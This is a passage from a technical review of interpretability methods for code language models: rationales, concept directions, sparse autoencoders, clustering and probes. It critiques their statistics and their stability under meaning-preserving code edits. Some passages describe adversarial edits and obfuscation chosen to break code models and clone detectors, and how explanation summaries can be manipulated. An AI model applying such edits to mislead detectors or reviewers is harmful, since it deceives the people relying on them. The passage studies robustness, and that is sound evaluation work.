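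After this extra training, the explanations may not describe the original model. Vafa and colleagues report that the training didn't hurt performance on complete, unseen text, which suggests that the two models are similar. But one of their experiments shows that models can perform equally well on complete inputs and still behave differently on partial ones. They trained two small models on strings of 17 random binary digits, each string followed by its more common digit. One model was trained only on complete strings, and the other also on strings with digits missing. Both did equally well on complete strings, but the model trained only on those didn't become less confident when given only a few digits.

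Rationales depend on how a model behaves on partial inputs, so two models that perform equally well on complete programs can have different rationales. Khati and colleagues can't appeal to equal accuracy either, since they justify explanations by arguing that accuracy doesn't reveal a model's reasons. The simplest solution is to deploy the fine-tuned model, since that is the model the explanations describe. A team that wants to keep the original could at least check how often both models predict the same token and whether their rationales agree on short prompts, where the original's predictions are less likely to degrade.

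The extra training also limits the method to models whose weights the researchers can change, although greedy search alone needs only output probabilities.

### From rationales to a table of categories

CodeQ records its rationales in a matrix with a 1 wherever token i belongs to the rationale for token j. Khati and colleagues then replace the tokens with categories, such as "loops", "exceptions" and "noun". They use Tree-sitter to categorize the code and a language-processing toolkit to categorize English words in comments and names. For a second model, which writes Java tests, they also group the input by location, for instance into the method under test and the fields of its class.

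The smaller matrix shows which categories influence which others, but it no longer contains the tokens' positions. If the rationale for an `else` includes an `if`, the matrix has the same entry whether that `if` is directly above the `else` or is an unrelated one 40 lines earlier. An entry linking conditionals to conditionals is therefore weak evidence that the model matches each `else` to the correct `if`.

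Because the model generates text with some randomness, Khati and colleagues run 30 trials for each prompt. They use 100 prompts in each of four formats, ranging from a written description alone to a description with the function's signature and body, which gives 12,000 generated sequences. They then combine the matrices with a function the user chooses, such as the mean, median or maximum. The maximum emphasises influences that are strong in a few programs, which the median can hide completely.

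Running thirty trials averages out the randomness in generation, but it doesn't make the 100 prompts more representative of Python code. In the Java experiment, the trials may not have been comparable, because the generated tests averaged 83 tokens at the start and only about 47 by the thirtieth trial. A drop that large would be unexpected if the trials differed only by chance.

CodeQ borrows its way of dividing code into syntactic categories from ASTrust, a 2024 method. ASTrust maps the model's confidence in its predictions onto parts of the syntax tree, for a single snippet or a whole dataset, rather than identifying influential tokens. A developer could learn from a low score for loops that the model has low confidence when writing them, but not what it bases them on. Sharma and colleagues object that ASTrust depends on grammatical categories fixed in advance, which is also true of CodeQ.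 Neither can report a concept that doesn't correspond to a grammatical category, such as "input that nobody has validated", unless someone adds it to the categories.

### Concept directions

A researcher who already has such a concept in mind can look for its direction. The usual procedure is to take the average activation of snippets with the concept at one layer and subtract the average for snippets without the concept:

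v = (1/n₁) Σ zᵢ⁺ − (1/n₀) Σ zᵢ⁻

The vectors z⁺ come from the n₁ snippets with the concept, and the vectors z⁻ come from the n₀ snippets without it. The score of a new activation z along this direction is v · z.

Another option is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets and use its weights as the direction. Ridge regression, for example, finds the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xᵀw‖² + λ‖w‖²

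where X contains the activations, y is +1 for snippets with the concept and −1 for the others, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the two approaches are closely related. If both sets are the same size and λ is large enough, ridge regression gives almost exactly the same direction as subtracting the averages.

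They also derive that the expected direction is μ₁ − μ₀, the true average for inputs with the concept minus the true average for the comparison inputs. The comparison set therefore matters as much as the concept set, though researchers often choose it rather arbitrarily.

In a hypothetical example, an activation has only two numbers, one that rises with error handling and one that rises with function length. Functions with error handling average (4, 6). If the comparison functions are short and average (1, 1), the direction, which is the difference between the two averages, is (3, 5) and points more towards length than towards error handling. If the comparison functions are equally long and average (1, 6), the direction is (3, 0), which points only towards error handling.

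Suppose a long function without error handling is at (1, 9) and a short one with it is at (4, 2). The direction (3, 5) gives the long function a score of 48 and the short one a score of 22, so it wrongly ranks the function without error handling higher. The direction (3, 0) gives them scores of 3 and 12, which is the correct order. Both directions come from the same model and the same examples of error handling.

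Collecting more examples doesn't fix this. Schnoor and colleagues show that the random variation in the direction shrinks as the sets grow, but if the additional comparison functions are also short, the researcher only gets a more precise estimate of (3, 5). Repeating the procedure with random samples from the same pool has the same limitation. A more informative test would be to change the type of comparison function, for example from short to long, and see whether the direction stays the same.

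Paired examples help for the same reason. If each flawed function is paired with its repaired version, most of what the two share, such as length and naming style, cancels out in the subtraction. Anything the repairs have in common remains, so if most of them add a check, the direction for "vulnerable" will partly represent having one fewer `if` statement.

Researchers can also test whether a concept raises or lowers the model's score for a class. They take the gradient of that score with respect to the activation and compute its dot product with v. A positive result means that a small step in the concept's direction would raise the score. The share of inputs with a positive result summarises the concept's influence on that class.

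Schnoor and colleagues showed that someone who controls the direction can manipulate this summary. They searched for directions that would push the results for chosen classes towards whichever sign they wanted, and the results for an image classifier shifted accordingly. They constructed this worst case in the space of activations, so it doesn't show how much an honest but careless choice of comparison inputs would distort an explanation. Their experiments used images, time series and artificial data, so the effects may differ in size in code models, but the formula for the expected direction doesn't depend on the type of data.

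### Sparse autoencoders

Neuron-level methods record what each neuron (a single number in an activation) responds to. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to Python syntax, academic citations, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

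A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them again. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a much longer list a(x), and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from that list. Tahimic and Cheng used ready-made autoencoders for Google's open model Gemma 2, whose lists are about eight times as long as the activations:

a(x) = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a(x) W_dec + b_dec

The matrices W and the vectors b are learned. Each position in the list is a feature, and the corresponding row of W_dec is the direction that feature adds to the rebuilt activation. JumpReLU sets each number to zero if it is below a learned threshold. With a threshold of 1 for every feature, the values 0.3, 2.1 and 0.8 would become 0, 2.1 and 0, so the decoder would add 2.1 times the second feature's direction and nothing for the other two.

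Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, and ‖a(x)‖₀ is the number of features that aren't zero. A larger λ produces shorter explanations but usually a less accurate reconstruction. Other versions penalise the sum of the features' absolute values, or keep the K largest features and set the rest to zero. In each case, the hope is that a feature will stand for a single concept, because only a few concepts are relevant to any one token, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The explanation also omits any part of the activation that the decoder fails to rebuild, even if the model uses it.

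The features are identified only by number. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic approach to labeling them, which is to show a language model some texts on which a feature is strongly active and some on which it isn't, and ask what distinguishes them. A language model can then mark whether new texts contain the suggested concept, and researchers compare these marks with the feature's actual values. This tests the label more directly than asking whether it sounds reasonable, but a good score only means that the label predicts when the feature is active.

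### Picking features for a task

An autoencoder has thousands of features per layer, so researchers have to select the relevant ones. Tahimic and Cheng wanted features related to correct code. They had the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 solve problems from MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python tasks, and counted a solution as correct if it passed all three tests for the problem. They first removed features that were active on more than 2% of a general text sample, since those probably reflect common language patterns. Then they ranked the others in two ways, using half of the problems:

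t = (μ₊ − μ₋) / √(σ₊²/N₊ + σ₋²/N₋)

s = f₊ − f₋

The plus signs refer to problems the model solved and the minus signs to those it failed. The t-statistic compares how strongly a feature is active in the two groups, relative to how much its values vary. The separation score s compares how often the feature is active in each group. Tahimic and Cheng used t to choose features for predicting errors and s to choose features for steering, reasoning that a feature that works like a switch is better suited to an intervention. They also reversed both rankings to find features associated with incorrect code.

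In the t-statistic as printed, the averages μ and standard deviations σ cover only the cases in which a feature was active, but N counts all cases. A feature active in 5 of 200 cases in each group would get a value more than six times as high as the standard formula gives, so the ranking favours features that are rarely active.

The size of the search adds to the difficulty, since there are more than 14,000 features in each of 26 layers, or over 360,000 before filtering. If the features were independent of each other and unrelated to correctness, the largest t-statistic would still be about 4.7 by chance. The two selected features scored 5.1 and 5.7. Filtering and the similarity between features lower the chance value somewhat, but the scores alone are modest evidence. Tests on problems not used in the selection are much more informative, and Tahimic and Cheng set aside 40% of the problems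 for them.

The researchers also recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so a feature selected there can't be responding to a bug in the finished program. It might reflect something like the model's grasp of the problem, or just the difficulty of the task. The name "code-correctness feature" describes the labels the researchers used to select the feature, not necessarily what it represents.

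When the concept is known in advance, a simpler method than a sparse autoencoder often does better. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features did not outperform classifiers trained directly on activations. They suggest this is because the autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. They recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering concepts that nobody has thought to specify, but note that newer versions have narrowed the gap on known concepts. For code, this would mean using a concept direction to check whether a detector represents freed pointers, and a sparse autoencoder to search for accidental cues that no one suspects.

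### Requirements and assumptions

The table sets out what a team would need for each method and what it would have to take for granted.

| Method | Needs | Yields | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoA | Activations and gradients, a body of code, and a language model to write labels | A named group of similar tokens for each high-scoring token | Tokens with similar activations play similar roles, and the excluded common tokens can be ignored |
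| CodeQ | A model that researchers can fine-tune, its output probabilities, and a parser | A matrix of which syntactic categories influence which others | The fine-tuned model has the same reasons as the original, and tokens that suffice for a prediction are the ones the model used |
| ASTrust | The model's confidence in its predictions, and a parser | The model's confidence for each syntactic category | The categories of the grammar are the ones that matter to the reader |
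| Concept direction | Activations, and examples with and without a chosen concept | A score for how strongly the concept is present | The two sets of examples differ only in the concept, and a single direction captures it |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, a trained autoencoder, and a way to name and select features | A short list of active features for each token | A few directions capture what matters in an activation, and each has a single meaning |

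## Do the concepts match the structure of programs?

A parser sorts a program's tokens into grammatical categories without using a language model, so the syntax tree provides an independent check on a model's concepts. If most tokens in a latent cluster share a category, the cluster corresponds to something a programmer would recognise. This check can test CoCoA's clusters but not CodeQ's categories, because CodeQ takes them from the syntax tree. An evaluation of CodeQ has to test instead whether sorting tokens into these categories reveals anything about the model.

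### Pure clusters and covered categories

Sharma and colleagues use two measures, both based on the overlap between a cluster E and the set H of all tokens in one category. A cluster counts as aligned if, for at least one category,

|E ∩ H| / |E| ≥ θ

where θ is a threshold such as 90%. A cluster of 200 tokens then needs 180 from a single category. A category counts as covered if at least one cluster meets the same condition for it.

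The table gives alignment and coverage at the 90% threshold for clusters from each model's last layer. Sharma and colleagues tested CodeBERT and UniXCoder both before and after further training on three tasks. The last column gives the share of clusters whose tokens mostly begin with the same letters, at a lower threshold of 80%. (For DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, that figure comes from layer 12 and the others from layer 27.)

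| Model and further training | Clusters aligned, of 350 | Categories covered | Overall score | Clusters with a shared prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, none | 328 | 50.0% | 0.719 | 32.9% |
| CodeBERT, syntax-tree categories | 341 | 76.4% | 0.869 | 35.1% |
| CodeBERT, compilation errors | 306 | 34.7% | 0.611 | 37.1% |
| CodeBERT, programming language | 295 | 12.7% | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| UniXCoder, none | 96 | 6.9% | 0.172 | 10.6% |
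| UniXCoder, syntax-tree categories | 343 | 66.7% | 0.823 | 32.3% |
| UniXCoder, compilation errors | 248 | 27.8% | 0.493 | 34.3% |
| UniXCoder, programming language | 227 | 14.7% | 0.398 | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, none | 274 | 27.8% | 0.530 | 26.0% |

The overall score is the average of the two columns before it. For CodeBERT without further training, 328 of 350 clusters is 0.937 and the coverage is 0.5, so the score is (0.937 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.719. The same calculation reproduces the other eight scores.

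This average can be misleading, so the two figures are more useful separately. CodeBERT's clusters covered 36 categories, or 50%, so the full list has 72. If a model had 350 clusters that all contained only variable names, every cluster would count as aligned, one category out of 72 would be covered, and the overall score would be 0.507. That is almost as high as DeepSeek-Coder's score, even though the hypothetical model distinguishes nothing that a programmer cares about.

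Coverage isn't comparable across all the rows either, because the list of categories for the language task combines six programming languages. CodeBERT's 21 covered categories are 12.7% of about 165, so part of the apparent drop comes from the longer list.

Coverage is also easy to achieve, because the formula divides by the size of the cluster rather than the size of the category. Suppose a collection of programs contains 10,000 string literals, and five of them form a cluster of their own. The whole category then counts as covered, even if the other 9,995 literals are scattered across mixed clusters. Dividing by the size of the category, |H|, would give an overlap of 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues state no minimum cluster size, which would at least exclude the smallest cases. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022), an earlier study of clusters in models of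 English, counts only clusters with more than five different words.

Because the test is so lenient, a low result is more informative than a high one. Before further training, UniXCoder covered only 5 of the 72 categories, so its last layer didn't have even one small pure cluster for the other 67. Sharma and colleagues report that its alignment falls more steeply in the deeper layers than the other two models' alignment does, so an earlier layer would probably show better alignment.

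*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach and applied it to seven models of natural language. The formula as printed divides by the number of words in the human category, so a cluster would have to contain 90% of all nouns to match "noun". This is probably a misprint, because the paper also reports that about a quarter of the clusters in one model matched a part of speech, which is hard to reconcile with that formula.

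Between 43.6% and 72.4% of the clusters in those models matched some human category, compared with 94% for CodeBERT. Sajjad and colleagues averaged over all layers and used different categories, some of which depend heavily on context, so the gap doesn't show that CodeBERT grasps grammar better than a model of English does. They tried two kinds of syntactic category, and at most 7% of clusters matched one and at most 14% matched the other.

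A high score is not a sign of a good model either. XLNet outperformed BERT on a standard set of English tasks, but fewer of its clusters matched. Something similar may be true of code, since UniXCoder was the best language model in Weissberg and colleagues' comparison of vulnerability detectors.

### Grammar or spelling?

Chance is unlikely to explain CodeBERT's result. After filtering, about 310,000 tokens remained, or nearly 900 per cluster on average. Random groups of that size would almost never be 90% pure unless one category made up around 90% of all the tokens.

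Spelling is a more serious rival explanation. The keyword `return` belongs to the same category wherever it occurs, so a model that groups all its occurrences together produces a pure cluster without representing any grammar. The same is true of a cluster of variable names that all start with "sum". In the table, the three model versions with the fewest shared-prefix clusters also have the three lowest overall scores. This is consistent with spelling producing much of the alignment, but nine versions of three models can't establish it. In Sajjad and colleagues' study, up to 48% of clusters matched on shared strings of letters, and such matches were especially common in the two models with the highest overall figures.

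Two baselines could separate these explanations. Researchers could cluster the embeddings that enter the first layer, which contain no context, and see how many clusters are aligned. They could also run the same test on a copy of the model with random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders. In several settings, features from models with randomised weights got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models, so the scores couldn't show that the features reflected anything learned.

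The most direct test would count only tokens whose category depends on context. For example, a model can't distinguish the `<` in `count < limit` from the `<` in `List<String>` by spelling alone. Sharma and colleagues show individual examples of this kind, but they report none of these baselines, and their alignment figures combine such tokens with all the others.

In their experiments, training UniXCoder to label tokens with syntax-tree categories raised its number of aligned clusters from 96 to 343. The measure therefore seems to respond when a model has been taught those categories, although training on the other two tasks also raised the number, to 248 and 227.

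Their interpretation of the other results is harder to test. They read high alignment as evidence that a model has captured syntax. Where alignment falls, as CodeBERT's did after training on compilation errors or programming languages, they suggest that the model now represents more abstract concepts. They also suggest that clusters without a clear label may combine several concepts at a higher level. This could be true, but an unaligned cluster could also be a mixture of tokens with nothing important in common. If high and low alignment are both taken as signs that the model has learned concepts, alignment can't be evidence for either reading. The claim about abstraction needs a separate test, such as checking whether people who see half of an unaligned cluster can pick out the other half from a set of similar tokens.

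### Checking the labels

Alignment with the syntax tree only tests grammatical labels. A parser can't check labels such as "error reporting" or "mathematical operations", so Sharma and colleagues relied on human judgement. They compared GPT-4o's labels for 500 clusters with students' labels. After improvements to the prompt, 95.8% of GPT-4o's labels were acceptable. Its semantic labels were better than the students' in 83.2% of cases, and its syntactic labels were better in 38.4%. The paper doesn't report how many of the remaining syntactic labels were ties and how many were worse.

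The main text attributes these ratings to "human annotators", but the appendix describes a single expert who already knew the categories. With one annotator, there is no way to measure how often experts would agree. The questions also refer to "GPT-4o's" label and "the human label", so the expert evidently knew which was which. The "better than human" claim compares GPT-4o's labels with those written by undergraduates, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o's labels are as good as an expert's.

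By contrast, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptX*, had six linguists annotate clusters from BERT. The linguists first decided whether a cluster represented a meaningful concept at all, then whether it would make more sense combined with neighbouring clusters. CoCoA's expert only compared labels, and even the better of two labels is misleading if the cluster is meaningless. Asking about neighbouring clusters would also be useful for CoCoA, since its researchers chose the number of clusters by trial and error.

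Even an expert's approval is limited evidence, because a label that fits the displayed tokens can also fit many others. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and their scale also works for clusters. Support for a label is weak if it rests only on selected examples, better if the label predicts which unseen examples belong, and better still if it excludes examples that are easily confused with the real ones. For a cluster labelled "comparison operator", a good test is the less-than sign in `List<String>`. If the code model's activations put that sign in the cluster too, the label is wrong, even if it fits displayed tokens such as `>`, `==` and `!=`.

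### CodeQ's argument from entropy

Palacio, Khati and colleagues (2025), in *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations*, presented an earlier version of CodeQ. The version that Khati and colleagues presented at ICSE argues for grouping tokens into categories partly on the basis of entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

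Entropy is 0 bits when one outcome is certain and 3 bits when eight outcomes are equally likely. Khati and colleagues report an entropy of about 18 to 21 bits for tokens and about 10 bits for categories. They treat the lower entropy as an advantage of categories, since a less spread-out explanation should be easier to understand.

But a drop is almost guaranteed. Let Y be the group to which token X belongs. Since the token determines the group,

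H(X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the token that remains when the group is known. This remainder can't be negative, so grouping either lowers the entropy or leaves it unchanged. Take eight equally likely tokens and put them at random into two groups of four. The entropy falls from 3 bits to 1, even though the groups mean nothing. Putting all eight tokens into one group would reduce it to 0, which would be the best possible result by this standard and the least informative explanation.

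A comparison with random categories of the same sizes might therefore help, but Khati and colleagues don't report one. *KCluster* (2025), a study that groups exam questions by the knowledge they require, deals with a similar problem. It uses six measures of agreement between groupings, three of which correct for chance, so that a random grouping scores close to 0. *KCluster* warns that random assignment to a large number of groups can produce a score that looks meaningful on the other three.

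For entropy, though, a random baseline would only confirm that the measure cannot distinguish real categories from shuffled ones. The entropy of a set of categories depends on how much of the total each one contains, not on which tokens are in it. If researchers shuffled the category labels among equally weighted tokens, the category totals would stay the same and so would the entropy.

A better measure would be how much information the categories give about the model's output. Suppose that four of the eight tokens always lead the model to write `else` and the other four never do. A grouping that separates the two sets always lets a reader predict whether the model will write `else`, so it gives 1 bit of information about the output. A grouping that puts two tokens from each set in each group gives none, although both groupings have an entropy of 1 bit. Any grouping loses some detail, but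 good categories should preserve more information about the output than random ones do, and CodeQ's categories could fail that test.

The reported entropies are also puzzling. A distribution over about 30 categories can have an entropy of at most log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, whereas an entropy of 10 bits requires at least 1,024 outcomes. The 18 bits for tokens is also large, requiring at least 262,144 outcomes. The distributions must therefore range over something other than single categories, but the paper doesn't state what, so the size of the drop can't yet be interpreted.

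Khati and colleagues also report that grouping tokens into categories strengthens the signal. The median influence, which is based on the probabilities the model gave to the predicted tokens, was below 0.012 for tokens and about 0.07 for categories, roughly six times as high. Whether the increase is meaningful depends on how the method combines the values within a category. If it adds them or keeps the largest, grouping tokens at random would also raise the median.

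### Does the model prefer shallow syntax?

Khati and colleagues claim that CodeQ's Python model relies on shallow syntax and makes little use of program logic. They base this on how often each category of token appears in the rationales, the small sets of tokens that are enough to reproduce a prediction. Structural tokens, statements and expressions appear very often, and English nouns appear about 360,000 times. Loops and Boolean values appear only about 1,700 times each, and assertions about 1,000 times.

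The counts are uncertain because the text gives 1.19 million structural tokens, while the results table gives 69,100. Loops have a count of 1,700, so structural tokens are either 700 or about 40 times as common.

Neither ratio shows a preference, because programs contain far more structural tokens than loop keywords. Suppose a prompt contains 60 structural tokens and 2 loop tokens, and the rationales use 12 structural tokens and 1 loop token. The raw count favours structure by 12 to 1, but the model used half of the loop tokens and only a fifth of the structural ones. To support a claim about preference, researchers would have to divide each count by the number of tokens available in that category, and Khati and colleagues report no such correction. Palacio and colleagues noticed part of the problem in the earlier version, where they explain that some of their results arise because elements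 such as `return` come late in a function and so are rarely in the prompt.

Structural tokens were more frequent, but loops and exceptions tended to have more influence when they were part of a rationale. The median influence was 0.064 for structural tokens, 0.092 for loops and 0.187 for exceptions. Palacio and colleagues had found the same pattern, with the most frequent categories having lower probabilities than the least frequent ones. It also appears in the experiment with Java tests, where the fields of a class contributed the most tokens, about 11,000, but had an average influence of only 0.006, compared with 0.5 for the method under test.

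Ranking the categories by frequency gives a different order from ranking them by influence, and neither ranking establishes what the model understands. The data also don't show that the model prefers program logic, because the rare categories have few cases and their values vary a lot. Many of these cases come from repeated runs on the same prompts, so a handful of unusual functions could account for a high median.

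Part of the impression of shallowness comes from the category names. Palacio and colleagues list "expression" among the meaningless categories, but in Python the condition of an `if` or a `while` is an expression, and so is a comparison such as `count < limit`. Their list also has "errors", which includes ordinary English descriptions in the prompts because a Python parser can't parse them. When Palacio and colleagues separated the descriptions from the code, the overall distribution of categories hardly changed, but a reader who saw only the word "errors" would still think the model was using faulty code.

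Khati and colleagues also argue that the model adapts its strategy to the prompt. When the prompt contained only an English description, the average influence of assertions on exceptions was 0.490, which they interpret as a high-level semantic link. In the other three prompt formats it was between 0 and 0.018. But assertions appeared only about 1,000 times in total, so very few programs could account for the difference. Khati and colleagues also cite the influence of nouns on object-oriented code, which was 0.185 for English-only prompts. However, it was 0.138 for code-only prompts, and 0.018 and 0.013 for the two formats that combined a description with code. A gradual shift from code to language would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

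More repetitions wouldn't solve this. In the earlier version, Palacio and colleagues used resampling to ensure at least 100 values for each category, but drawing 100 values from five observations adds no new observations. Readers would need to know how many different programs each figure is based on.

### Information that a model contains but may not use

Probing classifiers test for program structure more thoroughly than clustering does. *DeepCodeProbe* (2024) describes one such probe, AST-Probe, which converts a program's syntax tree into a binary tree and then into three lists, one for the structure and two for the labels. These lists contain enough information to rebuild the original tree. The probe compresses the model's activations into a smaller space and tries to predict the lists from the compressed activations. If it succeeds, the activations must contain a good deal of the program's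 grammar.

*Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (2022) reports on two simpler tasks. In one, a classifier must decide whether two parts of a program are close together in the syntax tree, and in the other it must name the grammatical role of each token. The reasoning is that nobody could reconstruct the tree from activations that contained no information about it.

That is correct, but a probe can succeed at reconstructing a syntax tree for more than one reason. A program's text determines its syntax tree, so a powerful enough probe could work out the tree from information about the tokens alone, much as a parser does. The probe's accuracy would then reflect its own ability. Clustering avoids this particular problem because it doesn't train a classifier to find the categories. Sharma and colleagues make the related criticism that the regularity of code can inflate probing accuracy. A probe's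 failure is also ambiguous, since the information may be there in a form the probe can't read.

Even a perfect probe leaves open whether the model uses what the probe finds. Consider a hypothetical vulnerability detector whose activations consist of two numbers. The first, a, rises with the length of the function, and the second, b, is 1 if the function frees memory and 0 if it doesn't. The detector's final score is

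F = a

The detector does not use b, even though a probe that reads b identifies every function that frees memory, and clustering the activations might also produce a group labelled "memory release". If long functions free memory more often than short ones, b will still be correlated with the detector's warnings, and an explanation that mentions freed memory will often look right.

Real models may well contain such unused information. Code models learn by predicting tokens, and grammar helps with that. If a model is then trained to detect vulnerabilities, length or some other cue might be enough. The grammatical information can remain in the activations even if the new task doesn't depend on it.

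Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same distinction for sparse autoencoder features, noting that a feature can predict well without corresponding to a variable the model uses. Better probes or purer clusters can't settle the matter for the detector above, because they would only measure b more accurately. Settling it would require changing b but not a, and checking whether F stays the same.

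## Stability under edits that keep a program's meaning

Code allows a much cleaner test of an explanation's stability than ordinary text does. If somebody renames a local variable everywhere it occurs, and the new name doesn't clash with an existing one, the rules of most languages guarantee that the program will still do the same thing. If the explanation changes anyway, the cause lies in the model or the explanation method. Replacing a word with a synonym is a weaker test for a text classifier, because synonyms such as "cheap" and "inexpensive" differ slightly in meaning, so a changed explanation might be correct.

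In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) argued that a developer exploring an unfamiliar codebase should not get completely different explanations for similar pieces of code. They meant descriptions of code that a model writes, but the demand is also reasonable for explanations of how the model works. In their example, the model code2seq gave a Java function its correct name, `indexOfTarget`, but suggested `search` after the researchers added statements that print log messages. The second name is vaguer but hardly wrong, since finding a target's position is a search. A fair test therefore has to compare what two explanations claim as well as their wording.

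It also needs some notion of how large an edit is. Ramakrishnan and colleagues simply count edits. They imagine an adversary who may apply any k edits from a fixed list and picks the sequence q that does the most damage:

max L(w, q(x), y), over all sequences q of k edits

Here x is the program, y is the right answer, w stands for the model's weights, and L measures the model's error. To test an explanation E, one can replace the error with a distance d between explanations:

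max d(E(x), E(q(x))), over all sequences q of k edits

A small average change under random edits is a much weaker requirement than a small maximum change. code2seq's F1 score of 41.4 fell by 3.8 points when the researchers inserted print statements with random text, and by 10.2 points when they used the model's gradients to choose the text. Renaming a function's parameters lowered the score by 0.3 points with random names and 4.7 with chosen ones. A small average change may be enough for a developer who wants explanations to stay the same after ordinary code cleanup, but a security reviewer should care about the maximum, because an attacker can choose the edit.

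### Is the meaning really the same?

No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing, as Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) note in *Auto-SPT*. This doesn't stop anyone from proving that one particular kind of edit is safe, but the proof usually depends on conditions that are easy to forget. Take the edit that mirrors a comparison:

```
a < b                  becomes   b > a
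next(it) < next(it)    becomes   next(it) > next(it)
```

The first line is safe for ordinary numbers. In the second, each call to `next(it)` fetches the next value from a sequence. If the sequence starts with 1 and 2, the original evaluates 1 < 2, which is true, while the edited version evaluates 1 > 2, which is false.

Researchers mostly rely on tests to catch such cases. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, checked that every edited program still passed the assertions that came with it, and Hooda and colleagues ran unit tests. A program can pass all its tests and still behave differently on an untested input, so "meaning-preserving" in this research usually means that researchers found no difference in testing.

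Hooda and colleagues' tool, Auto-SPT, writes such edits automatically. Given five programs, a language model proposes a kind of edit not yet on the list, then writes several candidate programs to carry it out. The researchers try each candidate on 1,000 programs and keep the one that best combines passing the tests with causing errors in a clone detector, a model that judges whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

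Many edits apply to only some programs. Of the 20 new kinds of edit that Auto-SPT produced, one worked on 840 out of 1,000 programs and another on 11. A human-written tool for swapping the two branches of an `if` statement worked on 241 programs, and the one Auto-SPT wrote worked on 218.

The choice of edits also affects how stable a model looks. Hooda and colleagues list eleven earlier studies, of which ten renamed variables but only one unrolled loops. They fine-tuned CodeBERT to detect clones, so it should give a distance of 0 for equivalent programs and 1 for unrelated ones. When they searched for the most damaging combination of four familiar edits, using an earlier team's implementations, the average distance between a program and its edited version was 0.243. With the 20 new edits, it was 0.947. Some of these edits look more like deliberate obfuscation than anything a developer would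 write, so the second figure matters mainly for code from someone who wants to hide what it does.

### CoCoA's Cluster Sensitivity Index

Sharma and colleagues measured how much editing the code changes CoCoA's clusters. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 12 before an edit may correspond to cluster 207 after it. They therefore had to match the clusters first, then compare them.

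The overlap between an old cluster c and a new cluster c′ is their Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both divided by the number in at least one:

J(c, c′) = |c ∩ c′| / |c ∪ c′|

A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, then finds the one-to-one matching π that makes the total overlap as large as possible. The Cluster Sensitivity Index (CSI) is one minus the average overlap of the K matched pairs:

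CSI = 1 − (1/K) Σᵢ J(cᵢ, π(cᵢ))

An index of 0 means that the clusters are identical, and 1 means that no matched pair shares a token.

Suppose that a tiny model has three clusters before an edit: A = {`<`, `>`, `==`, `!=`}, B = {`if`, `else`, `while`} and C = {`count`, `limit`}. After the edit, the clusters are X = {`if`, `else`}, Y = {`<`, `>`, `==`, `while`} and Z = {`count`, `limit`, `!=`}. The overlaps are:

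| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3/5 | 1/6 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The best matching is A with Y, B with X and C with Z. The average overlap is (0.6 + 0.667 + 0.667) / 3 = 0.644, so the index is 0.356.

Only two of the nine tokens (22%) moved. The index is higher because each moved token reduces the overlap of both the cluster it leaves and the cluster it joins. If every cluster kept its size and exchanged a share f of its members, the overlap would be (1 − f)/(1 + f). An index of 0.325 would then correspond to replacing about 19% of each cluster, and 0.469 to about 31%.

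Sharma and colleagues report these values for their eleven edits:

| Edit | CSI |
|---|---|
| Reordering statements | 0.469 |
| Inserting instrumentation (code that records what the program does) | 0.440 |
| Inserting statements that do nothing | 0.416 |
| Making minimal changes to upper and lower case | 0.334 |
| Varying the upper and lower case of identifiers | 0.328 |
| Renaming identifiers | 0.325 |
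| Changing the scope of variables | 0.321 |
| Turning `switch` statements into conditionals | 0.301 |
| Introducing pointers | 0.266 |
| Negating conditions | 0.232 |
| Substituting canonical identifiers | 0.000 |

The paper presents its headline average of 0.288 as evidence that the concepts are stable. This average covers 14 rows, but only eleven of them are edits. The other three are versions of the model with further training, with values of 0.606, 0 and 0. The average for the eleven edits, recalculated from the published values, is 0.312. The value for canonical identifiers is exactly 0, which suggests that this edit left the programs unchanged. Without it, the average is 0.343.

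The two zeros among the further-trained models are also odd. If those rows compare each model's clusters with the original model's, an index of 0 means further training changed no clusters. But CodeBERT had fewer aligned clusters after training on compilation errors, which couldn't happen if the clusters were identical. The rows may compare something else, but either way they don't belong in an average about edits.

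### What counts as stable?

Sharma and colleagues don't report how much the clusters change when only the random seed changes, and this missing baseline matters more than the correction from 0.288 to 0.343. K-means starts from randomly chosen centres, so different seeds can produce different clusters. Suppose that clustering the same unedited code with two different seeds gave an index of 0.30. Renaming, at 0.325, would then have almost no effect, and CoCoA's concepts would be more stable than the table suggests, although users would have to worry about the seed. If two seeds gave an index of 0.02, nearly all of the change would be due to renaming. The zero for canonical identifiers can't serve as the baseline, because it probably means that Sharma and colleagues used the same seed both times.

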